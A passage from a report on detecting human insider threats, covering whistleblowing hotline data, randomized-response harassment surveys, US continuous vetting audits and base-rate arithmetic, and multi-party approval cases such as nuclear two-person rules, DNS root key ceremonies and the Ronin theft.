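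The data came from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines and benefits from the finding. Every company in the study was a NAVEX client, and US law has required listed companies to have an internal reporting system since 2002. The study therefore compares companies whose hotlines receive many reports with those whose hotlines receive few, and can't show what happens without a hotline. It also provides little evidence about theft or sabotage. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, compared with 12% for misuse of company assets and 0.7% for accounting.

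### Anonymous and named reports

The latest figures on anonymity also come from the vendor NAVEX. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators found 34% of the anonymous reports at least partly correct, compared with 50% of the named ones. Safecall (2026), a rival vendor, found that 56% of cases were anonymous.

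The gap of 16 percentage points doesn't all come from anonymity, because anonymous and named reports tend to arrive by different routes:

| Route | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Other, mostly in person | 3% | 60% |

People who report in person nearly always give their names, and investigators confirm their reports most often. But investigators confirm web reports more often than telephone reports, even though web reports are more often anonymous. However, NAVEX leaves out cases that closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably end that way more often, so the true gap in confirmation rates between named and anonymous reports may be wider.

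Investigators often cannot ask anonymous reporters follow-up questions, because at the median organisation only 31% of these reporters returned to the system even once after filing. That share was up from 26% in 2024 but below the peak of 36% in 2019. Still, an organisation that matched the median figures would get about 45% of its confirmed cases from anonymous reports. Some of those reporters would presumably have given their names if they had to, but an organisation that refused anonymous reports would risk losing the others' reports.

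The 55% describes a typical organisation, not all reports together. NAVEX's breakdown by type of complaint implies that about 28% of all reports were anonymous. Among reports about misused assets, the share was 21%, closer to the 14% of tips that were anonymous in the fraud examiners' survey. People seem more willing to give their names when reporting missing money than when reporting a colleague's bullying, perhaps because documents can support their claims. Investigators substantiated 74% of the reports about misused assets.

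Reporting is also much too slow to stop an action that does its damage within hours. The median report arrived eight days after the incident, and the median case took 28 days to close. That is quick compared with the 12 months a typical fraud lasts.

### When only one person could have known

Anonymity hides a reporter among the other people who could have made the report. If ten technicians could have seen a colleague copy a file, suspicion falls on all ten, but if only one could have, an investigation gives that person away even when the report carried no name. The culprit can therefore warn the only witness in advance that any investigation will bring revenge.

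Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model an employer who wants to catch an employee's misconduct when the only witness can't prove it. If the employer investigates after every complaint and only then, each investigation reveals that the witness complained, so the culprit knows exactly when to retaliate. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, concludes that employers who respond too closely to the information they receive stop receiving any.

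The remedy is to make action depend less on complaints, for instance by also investigating some randomly chosen cases in which nobody complained. An investigation then no longer proves that the witness spoke. Speaking up also adds less to the witness's danger, because a silent witness may face an angry culprit too. If the employer investigates a fifth of the cases without complaints, the chance of that is one in five.

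Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend getting people to complain first and strengthening enforcement afterwards, without letting investigations reveal any more about who complained. An employer would start with mild consequences and act at random often enough that witnesses are willing to speak, and only then make the consequences more serious.

### Random noise in a factory survey

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a related method in a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of one Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Interviewers asked each worker whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For a randomly chosen group of workers, the system recorded the answers as given. For the others, it recorded every yes as a yes but changed one in five noes to a yes, and the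 interviewer explained this before asking.

Suppose 1,000 workers answer the question about physical harm, and 57 say yes. The system also records a yes for about 189 of the 943 who say no, for a total of 246. If the records leaked, a worker with a recorded yes would have only a 23% chance (57 out of 246) of having actually said yes. The company can still work out the percentage of workers who said yes. It subtracts the 20% that would have been recorded if everyone had said no, then divides by the remaining 80%, so a recorded rate of 24.6% becomes (24.6 − 20) ÷ 80, or about 5.7%.

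That is the rate Boudreau and colleagues estimated. The table compares it with what workers said when asked directly, and with what the company would have known from its own complaint channels:

| Type of harassment | Company's own channels | Direct question | Question with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

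If the last column is right, the company's channels had picked up only a sixth to a quarter of the harassment. Those figures in the last column are probably still too low, since some victims would keep quiet despite the noise.

In the main analysis, noise raised reports of threats by 45% (4.5 percentage points), physical harassment by 290% (4.4 points) and sexual harassment by 271% (4.8 points), compared with the plainest version of the survey. The two harassment baselines were tiny, equivalent to about six and seven workers, so the percentage-point increases are more reliable. None of these increases is likely to be due to chance. Two other attempts to win workers' trust, friendly conversation beforehand and not asking which team they belonged to, had no clear effect.

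The script also told workers that the system made it safe to report an issue, so they may have responded to that reassurance rather than to the noise. Boudreau and colleagues checked this by asking everyone another sensitive question, about leave requests, without noise. Workers who had heard the reassuring script were no more likely to say yes, which suggests that most understood that the noise was what protected them. More than 90% also answered both test questions about the method correctly. The researchers still don't consider the question settled, and suggest repeating the experiment with the same script but only one forced yes in 100.

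In an older version of the method, respondents roll a die in private and say yes on certain numbers, regardless of the truth. Nervous people tend to ignore the die and say no, which weakens the protection for everyone else. If the system randomizes the answers instead, respondents can't undo it, but they have to trust whoever runs the system.

Noise protects a lone witness less than the 23% suggests, because a guilty supervisor knows more than an outsider does. If a supervisor has hit a worker and thinks there is an even chance that the worker will say so, a leaked yes should raise that estimate from 50% to 83%. If the system instead turned three in five noes into yeses, the figure would be about 63%. But an employer that applied that rate to investigations would investigate most of its innocent staff.

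The remedy is therefore most practical where an investigation is cheap and carries no stigma. A company that already runs surprise audits could make an audit prompted by a report look like one of the random ones. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses, such as a training course or a more thorough annual review, because firing someone over a record that is probably false would be unfair.

The survey also gives a reason not to wait for a second complaint before acting. On 40% of teams, at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, but a second did so on only 8% of those teams. Victims were probably less isolated than this suggests, because the estimate used about seven workers per team, while teams averaged 53 people. If 7.7% of a whole team had suffered sexual harassment, that would be about four people, and the estimate would have missed most of them. But workers who don't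 know about one another are in the same position as a sole witness when they decide whether to speak.

The company received only the overall totals, and no supervisor faced consequences because of a yes answer. So the experiment is evidence that noise gets people to complain, but it didn't test what happens when enforcement follows. Once a complaint can damage a career, some people will have reason to make false ones, and culprits will have more reason to retaliate.

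### Silence in cleared workplaces

The US government requires people with security clearances to report colleagues whose behaviour might endanger security. The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, studied how well this requirement works until the centre closed in October 2024 (OPA, *Personnel Security*).

Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, interviewed security and management staff in 20 agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. Nobody had precise figures, but the interviewees agreed that most reports were self-reports, that supervisors made very few reports about others, and that co-workers made even fewer.

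Loyalty was one reason why people didn't report colleagues. One manager said, "We work as a team and train as a team so we ..." People also feared harming a colleague or facing reprisals themselves, and many didn't know what the rules covered. They couldn't see how a colleague's drinking or debts threatened national security, so they gave the person the benefit of the doubt. An anonymous channel helps with the fear of reprisals, but not with loyalty or confusion about the rules.

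The focus groups insisted they would report a real threat, but the case of Jerry Whitworth, a member of John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy, gives reason to doubt this. Whitworth's colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission, saw classified papers in his locker and knew he took classified material home. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. By contrast, a colleague of Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, saw him carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building one Friday afternoon and reported it. Pollard's supervisor already wanted to get rid of him but had not suspected a security problem until then.

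Whitworth's case suggests that colleagues may see the evidence and explain it away, though two cases can't show how often colleagues speak up. A short list of things to report regardless of the explanation might help. *Personnel Security*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists behaviours that call for little or no speculation. Experts interviewed for PERSEREC's 2019 study of supervisors also wanted clearer rules and training based on realistic scenarios, and some thought people faced too few consequences for failing to report.

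A later study, *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), measured how much information gets lost after somebody in authority has it. It checked whether serious events in military and police records had matching reports in the system that tracks security clearances. The system had no matching report for 91% to 98% of positive drug tests, 86% to 93% of arrests, or 66% to 73% of criminal investigations. Across all event types in the study, the missing share ranged from 65% to 99%.

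These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because reports filed late or under the wrong heading counted as missing. They also include failures anywhere in the chain of supervisors, commanders and security managers, so they don't measure how often co-workers stay silent. Many security managers did the job as a side duty. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommend sending records such as failed drug tests to the clearance system automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether to report them, but this can't work for behavior that only a colleague has seen.

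### Rewards, retaliation and penalties

Money can persuade some people to report wrongdoing. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* cites a 2019 review by Nyreröd and Spagnolo, who concluded that well-run reward programmes help detect and deter corporate fraud. US programmes awarded $7.8 billion to whistleblowers between 1986 and 2020. Critics worry that rewards encourage people to entrap colleagues and make staff distrust one another. Most of the evidence comes from government programmes that pay for reports of fraud, and its relevance to sabotage or espionage is uncertain.

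Rewards may also change where people take their reports. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports after a 2010 US law offered money to people who report outside their company. The timing is consistent with the reward drawing some reports to the regulator, but doesn't prove that it did.

A reward doesn't make up for weak protection. Kenya's programme has been largely ineffective, according to U4, because whistleblowers there risk more than they can expect to gain. Organisations elsewhere can't easily tell how well they protect people. NAVEX found that investigators substantiated only 16% of complaints about retaliation in 2025, compared with 44% of all complaints at the median organisation. The low rate could mean that many of these complaints are mistaken, or that managers can easily invent another reason for a bad review. An organisation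 may also receive few complaints about retaliation even when it is common, since people who have already suffered for one report may not risk another.

What happens to the culprit can also affect how well a reporting channel works. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on reporting systems with mild and hesitant punishment, which it describes as usual in practice. In 2025, NAVEX's clients responded to confirmed complaints with more training and formal discipline, and with fewer dismissals in several major categories. NAVEX points out that colleagues are less likely to notice these responses, and so may conclude that reporting achieves nothing.

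But very heavy punishment can also discourage reporting. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a powerful person who may abuse several others. If the punishment on conviction far outweighs what the abuser gains from abuse, someone who has abused one person has a strong reason to leave the rest alone. Each victim then expects to be the only genuine accuser and hesitates to come forward, because reporting makes sense only if others report too. Reports come to depend on what people expect others to do, and are almost useless as evidence of what happened. Abuse is then common in the model despite the heavy punishment, and one remedy is to make the punishment lighter.

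Governments are unlikely to reduce the penalty for sabotaging a dangerous facility, but an employer can respond to a first report with a routine check and accuse no one until there is evidence. Colleagues who are unsure of what they saw would then have less reason to fear ruining an innocent person.

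## Government audits of continuous vetting

Continuous vetting uses computers to search criminal and other records, so it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a colleague's arrest. The programme covers millions of Americans, and auditors have been asking about its results since 2017. The government now publishes a fair amount about how many people the programme covers and how fast the vetting system works, but very little about whether it stops insiders.

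### From periodic reviews to automatic alerts

The US government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances on a schedule, usually every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. If an employee ran up debts a year after one review and kept quiet, the agency might not find out until the next. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, stopped offering these reviews at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The change is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018 and is led by a group of senior officials called the Performance Accountability Council. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 records the change.

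Vetting a new employee now takes up to six steps, the last of which is enrolment in continuous vetting, according to RAND, a research organisation. Computers then regularly check the person's name against records of crime, terrorism, credit, suspicious financial transactions and foreign travel, among others. One source is the FBI's Rap Back service, which keeps fingerprints on file and, according to DCSA, reports changes to people's criminal records in real time.

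A match produces an alert. A reviewer checks whether it concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue, and many alerts go no further. For the rest, investigators gather more facts and an official decides whether the person can keep the clearance. If the alert points to an imminent threat, the agency can cut off access first. The Energy Department orders a full reinvestigation only when it can't resolve an alert or something an employee has reported about themselves, according to the minutes of a federal advisory committee on industrial security (NISPPAC, 2026).

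The legal review before a contractor's employee loses a clearance catches mistakes. In one year, the responsible office reviewed 1,024 formal statements of the government's reasons and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong. Those cases include new applicants as well as people flagged by continuous vetting.

### Enrolment and alerts

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vetted workforce enrolled | 70% (April–June 2025) | 78% (April–June 2026) |
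| Share of "non-sensitive public trust" staff enrolled | 10% (April–June 2025) | 54% (April–June 2026) |
| Periodic reinvestigations scheduled per quarter | 2,811 (April–June 2025) | 73 (April–June 2026) |
| Alerts needing review per quarter | about 30,000 (fiscal year 2023) | over 100,000 (April–June 2025) |
| Pending follow-up investigations of alerts | 9,000 (start of April–June 2026) | 27,000 (end of April–June 2026) |

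The enrolment and reinvestigation figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's quarterly reports, and the pending investigation figures from its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The alert totals come from GAO's testimony to Congress in February 2026. The council says the national security workforce is already enrolled, so the recent growth in enrolment comes mostly from non-sensitive public trust staff. These staff could damage confidence in the government by abusing their posts, but could not damage national security.

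DCSA's own service covers just under four million people. An official said at a meeting in September 2026 that contractors made up about a quarter of the total. Trade press reports give different exact numbers of contractors, 948,000 in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) and 984,000 in a ClearanceJobs report, but the total is about the same either way.

Alert counts are harder to compare. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter, several times the government-wide figure that GAO quoted for mid-2025. The department must be counting something broader, perhaps every match before trivial ones are filtered out. It rated 92% of its alerts as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or about 10,000, as high. It took an average of 13 days to review its alerts.

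The backlog of follow-up investigations is more worrying than the number of alerts. It tripled in one quarter. Until an investigator resolves a case, the person may still have access. Contractors complain that an unresolved alert can also keep a trustworthy employee from moving to a new programme for months. DCSA says it sometimes struggles to reach the people concerned. ClearanceJobs reports that the companies want their security officers involved earlier, because those officers usually know where an employee is.

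### What the auditors found

In 2017, GAO asked for performance measures for the programme and a plan for its effect on agencies' resources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances, agreed. By the time of GAO's 2021 report, ODNI had still not assessed the programme, and its officials said they would act only once the programme was fully in place. By then nobody would be left outside the programme for comparison, which makes it a poor time to start.

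In December 2022, Congress gave ODNI until June 2023 to develop measures, including some for continuous vetting. The guidance came out in November 2023, and GAO has since marked both its suggestion to Congress and its recommendation on quality measures as implemented.

Even where measures exist, their results may be unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that seven agencies were supposed to give ODNI for April to June 2024. It found 118 inaccurate and 73 missing, so 63% were unreliable. The Treasury, for example, reported starting 51 Top Secret investigations of government staff, but its case files showed six.

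GAO's 63% includes every mismatch, however small, and 43 of the 118 inaccurate figures were off by less than 25%. Most of the errors in the timeliness figures came from one mistake at DCSA. Under the rules, DCSA should have set aside the slowest 10% of cases and used the remaining cases to calculate the average time for every stage. Instead, it set aside the slowest 10% again at each stage, which made every stage look faster. But GAO could compare the statistics only with the agencies' own case files, so it would have missed any errors in those files.

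Only 13 of the 305 statistics concerned continuous vetting, but they were among the worst. Six were for the average time to resolve an alert. Two of these were inaccurate, and the agencies had not supplied the other four. The other seven were for the average time to remove someone's access after a confirmed alert about an imminent threat, and only one of the seven agencies had supplied that figure. DCSA, which runs continuous vetting for most of the government, had not, because its computer systems don't record that time.

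Even with perfect data, both measures would show only speed. ODNI officials told GAO that they used the data they collected to assess progress only on timeliness. Their overall goal, to "establish and maintain a trusted workforce", is too broad to compare with any result. GAO recommended checking the data, giving agencies better guidance, naming an accountable official in each agency, and building evidence into ODNI's oversight. ODNI neither accepted nor rejected these four recommendations, but objected that it lacked the staff and powers to audit other agencies. The Performance Accountability Council said in its next progress report that ODNI would address the recommendations.

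GAO's February 2026 testimony was about the computer system meant to support continuous vetting. The Defense Department first planned to finish it in 2019 and now hopes to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027. The department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors by 2024, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Meanwhile, continuous vetting runs on older systems, and the number of alerts is rising. A third of the agencies GAO had surveyed said the delays had disrupted their move to continuous vetting. In 2021, GAO recommended that the department produce a reliable schedule, and it did not close that recommendation until August 2026.

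These findings are about management, and a badly managed programme can still catch people. The council's own rating of its work on risk, which fell from "fair" to "poor" in early 2026, is also about management. It reflects late upgrades and slow enrolment, so it would improve if the council met all its deadlines, even if the programme had never exposed a spy.

Counting the people who lose their clearances would not show whether continuous vetting works either. According to the minutes of the industrial security committee, 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end in approval. The rate could be that high because the workforce is honest or because the review is lax.

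### The officials' best case

The strongest official evidence for continuous vetting is that it finds problems sooner. In its report covering the end of 2025, the Performance Accountability Council gave DCSA's estimate that continuous vetting identifies problematic behaviour an average of three years earlier for people in high-risk posts (including those with Top Secret clearance) and seven years earlier for people in moderate-risk posts (including those with Secret clearance).

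These figures look a little high. If trouble is equally likely to begin at any point between two reviews, the next review will find it after half the interval on average, which is two and a half years for a five-year review and five years for a ten-year one. Employees would also have reported some of it themselves before then. But backlogs delayed many of the old reviews, which would lengthen the wait and might explain the difference. Finding trouble even two years sooner would be valuable, because an agency could help an employee with debts before a foreign service offered to pay them.

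The council also reports that the system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. An alert is "new" if neither the employee nor anyone else had already reported the matter. This rate is a better measure than enrolment because it counts information the agency would otherwise have lacked. Most agencies in GAO's survey said that continuous vetting had reduced risk, saved money or brought some other benefit, although they were judging a programme they run themselves.

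I think this is good evidence that continuous vetting finds arrests and debts that agencies used to miss. But most people with an arrest or a debt never betray anyone. To know how well the system detects insiders, we would need the share of betrayers and the share of loyal people it flags, and the government publishes neither.

### Ten betrayers in a million

Both shares matter because betrayal is so rare. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council report on screening government staff with lie detectors, is the classic statement of the problem. The Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than the evidence supported. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, and only about one in 200 of them would be a spy. If examiners raised the threshold to spare innocent people,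 only 41 people would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening. It accepted that the test might deter some people or prompt confessions, because people believe it works. But it warned that an agency overconfident in the test might relax its other precautions around someone who had passed.

Spies are probably much rarer than one in a thousand. Suppose an agency vets 1,000,000 people, ten of whom are betrayers, and its check flags 80% of betrayers and 1% of everyone else. That would be an excellent check. The result is:

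- betrayers flagged: 80% of 10 = 8
- loyal people flagged: 1% of 999,990 = about 10,000
- chance that a flagged person is a betrayer: 8 ÷ 10,008 = about 0.08%, or one in 1,250

Catching more of the betrayers would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, because false alarms far outnumber them. A check that flagged all ten would still flag 10,000 loyal people, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. For one alert in ten to be real, a check that catches eight of the ten could flag no more than 72 loyal people, or about one in 14,000. No search of debts and arrests will come close to that rate, because far more than one loyal employee in 14,000 gets into debt.

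The 1% in this example is close to the real rate of 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, a workforce of a million would produce about 11,300 alerts in three months and 45,000 in a year. If eight of the year's alerts concerned betrayers, that would be about one in 5,600.

The other alerts aren't necessarily mistakes, since an agency may have good reason to talk to an employee about a drink-driving arrest even if the employee would never sell a secret. But by this arithmetic an alert is very weak evidence of betrayal, and an agency that treated alerts as accusations would wrongly accuse thousands of people for each spy it found.

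Human review can improve the odds considerably if investigators look at evidence other than what caused the alert. Suppose they examine all 10,008 people, correctly clear 99% of the loyal ones and keep 80% of the betrayers under suspicion. About 100 loyal people and six betrayers remain, so one suspect in 17 is a betrayer, and the agency could investigate all of them thoroughly. But if the investigators look again at the debt that caused the alert, honest people in debt will fail the second check for the same reason as the first, and the odds will hardly improve. Careful review also takes time, which is why the growing backlog matters.

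### How the government could find out

Agencies could use records they already hold to estimate both missing shares: the share of spies the system would flag and the share of ordinary employees it flags. They could run the current searches on known spies' records as they stood in the years before anyone suspected them, and on the records of a random sample of staff. The results would still leave out spies whom nobody has caught, but they would include the comparison group that the Defense Department's figures on known spies lack.

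Agencies could also test the system by planting a fictitious arrest in the data and timing how long it took someone to act. This would measure how long it takes to remove access, which DCSA's systems don't record, at least for the kinds of trouble the testers thought to plant.

Deterrence is harder to measure, but researchers could study it while agencies are still enrolling their staff. Arrest and credit records, like the restaurants' till records, exist whether or not anyone searches them, so a researcher could compare staff who have just joined the programme with similar staff who are still waiting. The government plans to offer continuous vetting to its low-risk workforce from September 2027. If it enrolled agencies or offices in random order, it could find out whether enrolment makes people less likely to get into trouble or more likely to report it themselves. It could not measure the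 effect on espionage, which is too rare.

### What records can't reveal

Continuous vetting should work best against insiders motivated by money. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. He passed two polygraph tests while spying, but a routine search of property records and large cash transactions might have prompted questions years earlier. Foreign travel records can also help, although a trip to meet a handler looks much like a holiday.

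Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst, would have been harder to find because she had no unexplained money. She spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she objected to American policy in Latin America, and she took no payment beyond expenses.

Whether continuous vetting can detect coercion depends on what the blackmailer is using. Gambling debts may appear in a credit report, but an affair or a threat to a relative abroad will not. Employees deceived by an outsider may have nothing unusual in their records.

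Ending periodic reinvestigations may have made these people slightly harder to find. A Top Secret reinvestigation included interviews with the employee and with people who knew them, which might reveal a change in loyalties that no database would contain. Under the policy that DCSA (2026) announced in May, contractors' staff instead update a questionnaire every five years, so detection depends on their honesty. The effect is probably small, because colleagues seldom volunteer such information, but nobody seems to have measured it.

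A foreign intelligence service that knows which records the government searches can also adapt, by recruiting people with no debts or arrests and paying them in ways that leave no trace. A test on past spies would then overstate how many future ones the system will catch, because many of the past spies had no reason to keep their records clean.

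## Case records of multi-party approval and tamper-evident logs

For decades, some organisations have required several people to approve dangerous actions. Their records show how shared approval performs when the stakes are much higher than in a laboratory. The most useful cases concern nuclear weapons and materials, the key that secures the internet's naming system, and large stores of digital money.

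### The nuclear two-person rule

Armed forces routinely require two people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards require three, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). For civil sites, the IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in an area that holds the most sensitive material, and gives the two-person rule as one way to provide it. Each person needs an unobstructed view of both the other person and the material, so two technicians working back to back don't satisfy the rule. Managers should investigate any attempt to get around it.

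The rule targets lone insiders, who can do a lot of damage. In 2014, somebody at Belgium's Doel-4 nuclear plant drained the lubricant from the turbine. The Nautilus Institute's *SCENARIOS OF INSIDER THREATS TO JAPAN’S NUCLEAR FACILITIES AND MATERIALS* puts the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars and says investigators had not identified the culprit.

Two insiders acting together are harder to guard against than one, and the nuclear industry doesn't take that threat very seriously. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a survey in which most nuclear security experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider cases. In 1998, a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly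 enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. The Russian security service said it had foiled the plot.

Many of the crimes may have happened where no two-person rule applied, so the 10% is not the rule's failure rate. The share of frauds with several culprits is far higher in the fraud examiners' survey, which counts outside accomplices such as vendors.

Planners can't easily test a site against every possible conspiracy. A site with 200 staff has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible groups of three, each with its own combination of access and knowledge. The IAEA suggests evaluating measures that hinder collusion, such as dividing up access, instead of writing a scenario for each group.

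People also collude for reasons other than greed. In 1984 two bodyguards of the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, conspired to kill her after she had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. One had served her for years and the other was new to the post. Bunn and Sagan report that security planners had added staff at her residence because of death threats, but were preparing for an attack from outside.

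### When nobody looks

Two-person approval can also fail when both people are honest but neither checks. In August 2007 a US Air Force crew at Minot, North Dakota, loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them to Louisiana. For about 36 hours nobody knew the warheads were missing. Investigators found that several people had skipped inspections that would have revealed the error. A member of the flight crew checked only the missiles on the wing that carried the unarmed ones.

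People stop checking when checks rarely find anything. At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee in 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to assess alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work. A Russian institute that Bunn visited switched off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday, when work next door would set it off, and every insider knew it was off.

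Adding people may not improve security, and can weaken it. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned of three ways extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. One fault may disable several guards at once, each guard may leave the work to the others, and feeling safer may encourage everyone to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated these three effects and found support for two.

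How much this matters depends on how quickly people slacken. Bunn compares several assumptions about a guard who, working alone, would stop 75% of attacks. The table uses them to calculate the chance that at least one guard does the job, treating the guards as otherwise independent:

| Guards | Each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness | Each extra guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts it by 5% |
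|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first column, Sagan's example, leads to the absurd conclusion that six guards would be useless. Bunn considers the other versions more plausible but found no public data to settle the matter. He also points out that a site needs enough staff to operate a two-person rule at all, and that one traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. Still, in every column the second person adds more than the later ones. The same arithmetic applies to approvers who each assume someone else has read the request.

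### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers check that the answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures ends at a single root key. Anyone who stole that key and controlled some network traffic could pass off false answers as real. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Its IANA staff normally hold a ceremony every three months to sign the keys that the company Verisign uses for routine signing.

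The devices start only when the operators insert three of seven smartcards. Between ceremonies, the cards stay in the building, in deposit boxes inside a safe. Each box has two locks. IANA keeps one key to every box, and a volunteer called a crypto officer keeps the other. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) says these volunteers are not affiliated with IANA, ICANN or Verisign. Each site has its own seven officers, and seven more people hold shares of a recovery key, according to slides by Filip.

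Three corrupt crypto officers could not use the key on their own, because they would also need staff to open the safes. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* describes further checks. One employee follows a written script while another records every departure from it, two more open the safes, and an outside auditor watches. Members of the public can apply to attend. IANA publishes the script and streams the ceremony, and tries to have at least four crypto officers there in case one can't carry out their duties.

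In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the officers describes the job as witnessing the process as well as bringing a key. The officers check seals and serial numbers, and they vouch for the result to the engineers who rely on it. Small departures from the script seem to be common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America, called one recent ceremony the first in two years without any. A public list of minor faults is more reassuring than a perfect record because it suggests that someone is recording the faults that occur.

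Two ceremonies in 2020 had serious problems that did not involve an attack. On 11 February, the day before the first was scheduled, a safe in California would not open during maintenance. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. The crypto officers had flown in from around the world for a two-day visit, and the ceremony needed three of them. One officer recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that only three could stay for the extra days, and the ceremony went ahead on the evening of 15 February.

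Then the pandemic stopped international travel, and the existing signatures would last only until the end of June. InfoQ (2020) reported that the most likely plan was for ICANN's Californian staff to force open the officers' deposit boxes, possibly with a locksmith. In Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, IANA's head, Kim Davies, describes how four officers instead passed their credentials to IANA employees and watched remotely. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures rather than three.

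Both ceremonies satisfied the three-card rule, but in the second, employees of one organisation used all the cards, with the officers' consent. The abandoned plan shows that the outsiders' locks could delay the staff but not stop them for good. The main protection against the key's own custodians is that they would have to break into the boxes in front of cameras and auditors, and then explain themselves. This strongly deters people who want to keep their jobs and reputations, but it would be less effective against someone who needed the key only once and didn't mind being caught.

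ICANN could cope with both crises because its existing signatures would not expire for months. An emergency decision that needs three people within an hour leaves no comparable time to work around a problem.

Changing the root key is slower still. IANA published a new one in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's report that the change went as planned, although some systems had problems. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, two years after publishing its replacement. The long overlap gives operators time to set their systems to trust the new key.

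### Ronin: five approvals from one company

Digital money tests multi-party approval more harshly, because thieves constantly try to steal it and nobody can reverse a completed transfer. Many owners set up their funds so that a transfer needs signatures from a set number of keys. In the largest thefts, outsiders took over legitimate users' access or deceived those users, but the approval rule failed just as it would have against a corrupt insider.

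The Ronin network moved money in and out of an online game called Axie Infinity. Nine computers, called validators, each held a signing key for the funds, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. On 23 March 2022 thieves took 173,600 units of the currency ether and 25.5 million tokens linked to the dollar, together worth around $600 million. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

In an account published afterwards, the game's developer, Sky Mavis, said it ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to a separate body, the Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission. A thief who got into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain all five approvals.

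The five-of-nine rule was supposed to force thieves to defeat five separate validators. If each validator independently had a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least five of the nine would be compromised is about one in 30,000. But a temporary convenience had weakened this protection without changing the rule. If one break-in at Sky Mavis gives an attacker five keys, and that break-in also has a 5% chance of happening, the chance is about one in 20.

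Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried and failed to withdraw 5,000 ether. Every approval was technically valid, and apparently nobody was comparing the balance with what users were owed. Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold from five approvals to eight and promising to add validators, but a higher threshold helps only if other people actually control the extra keys.

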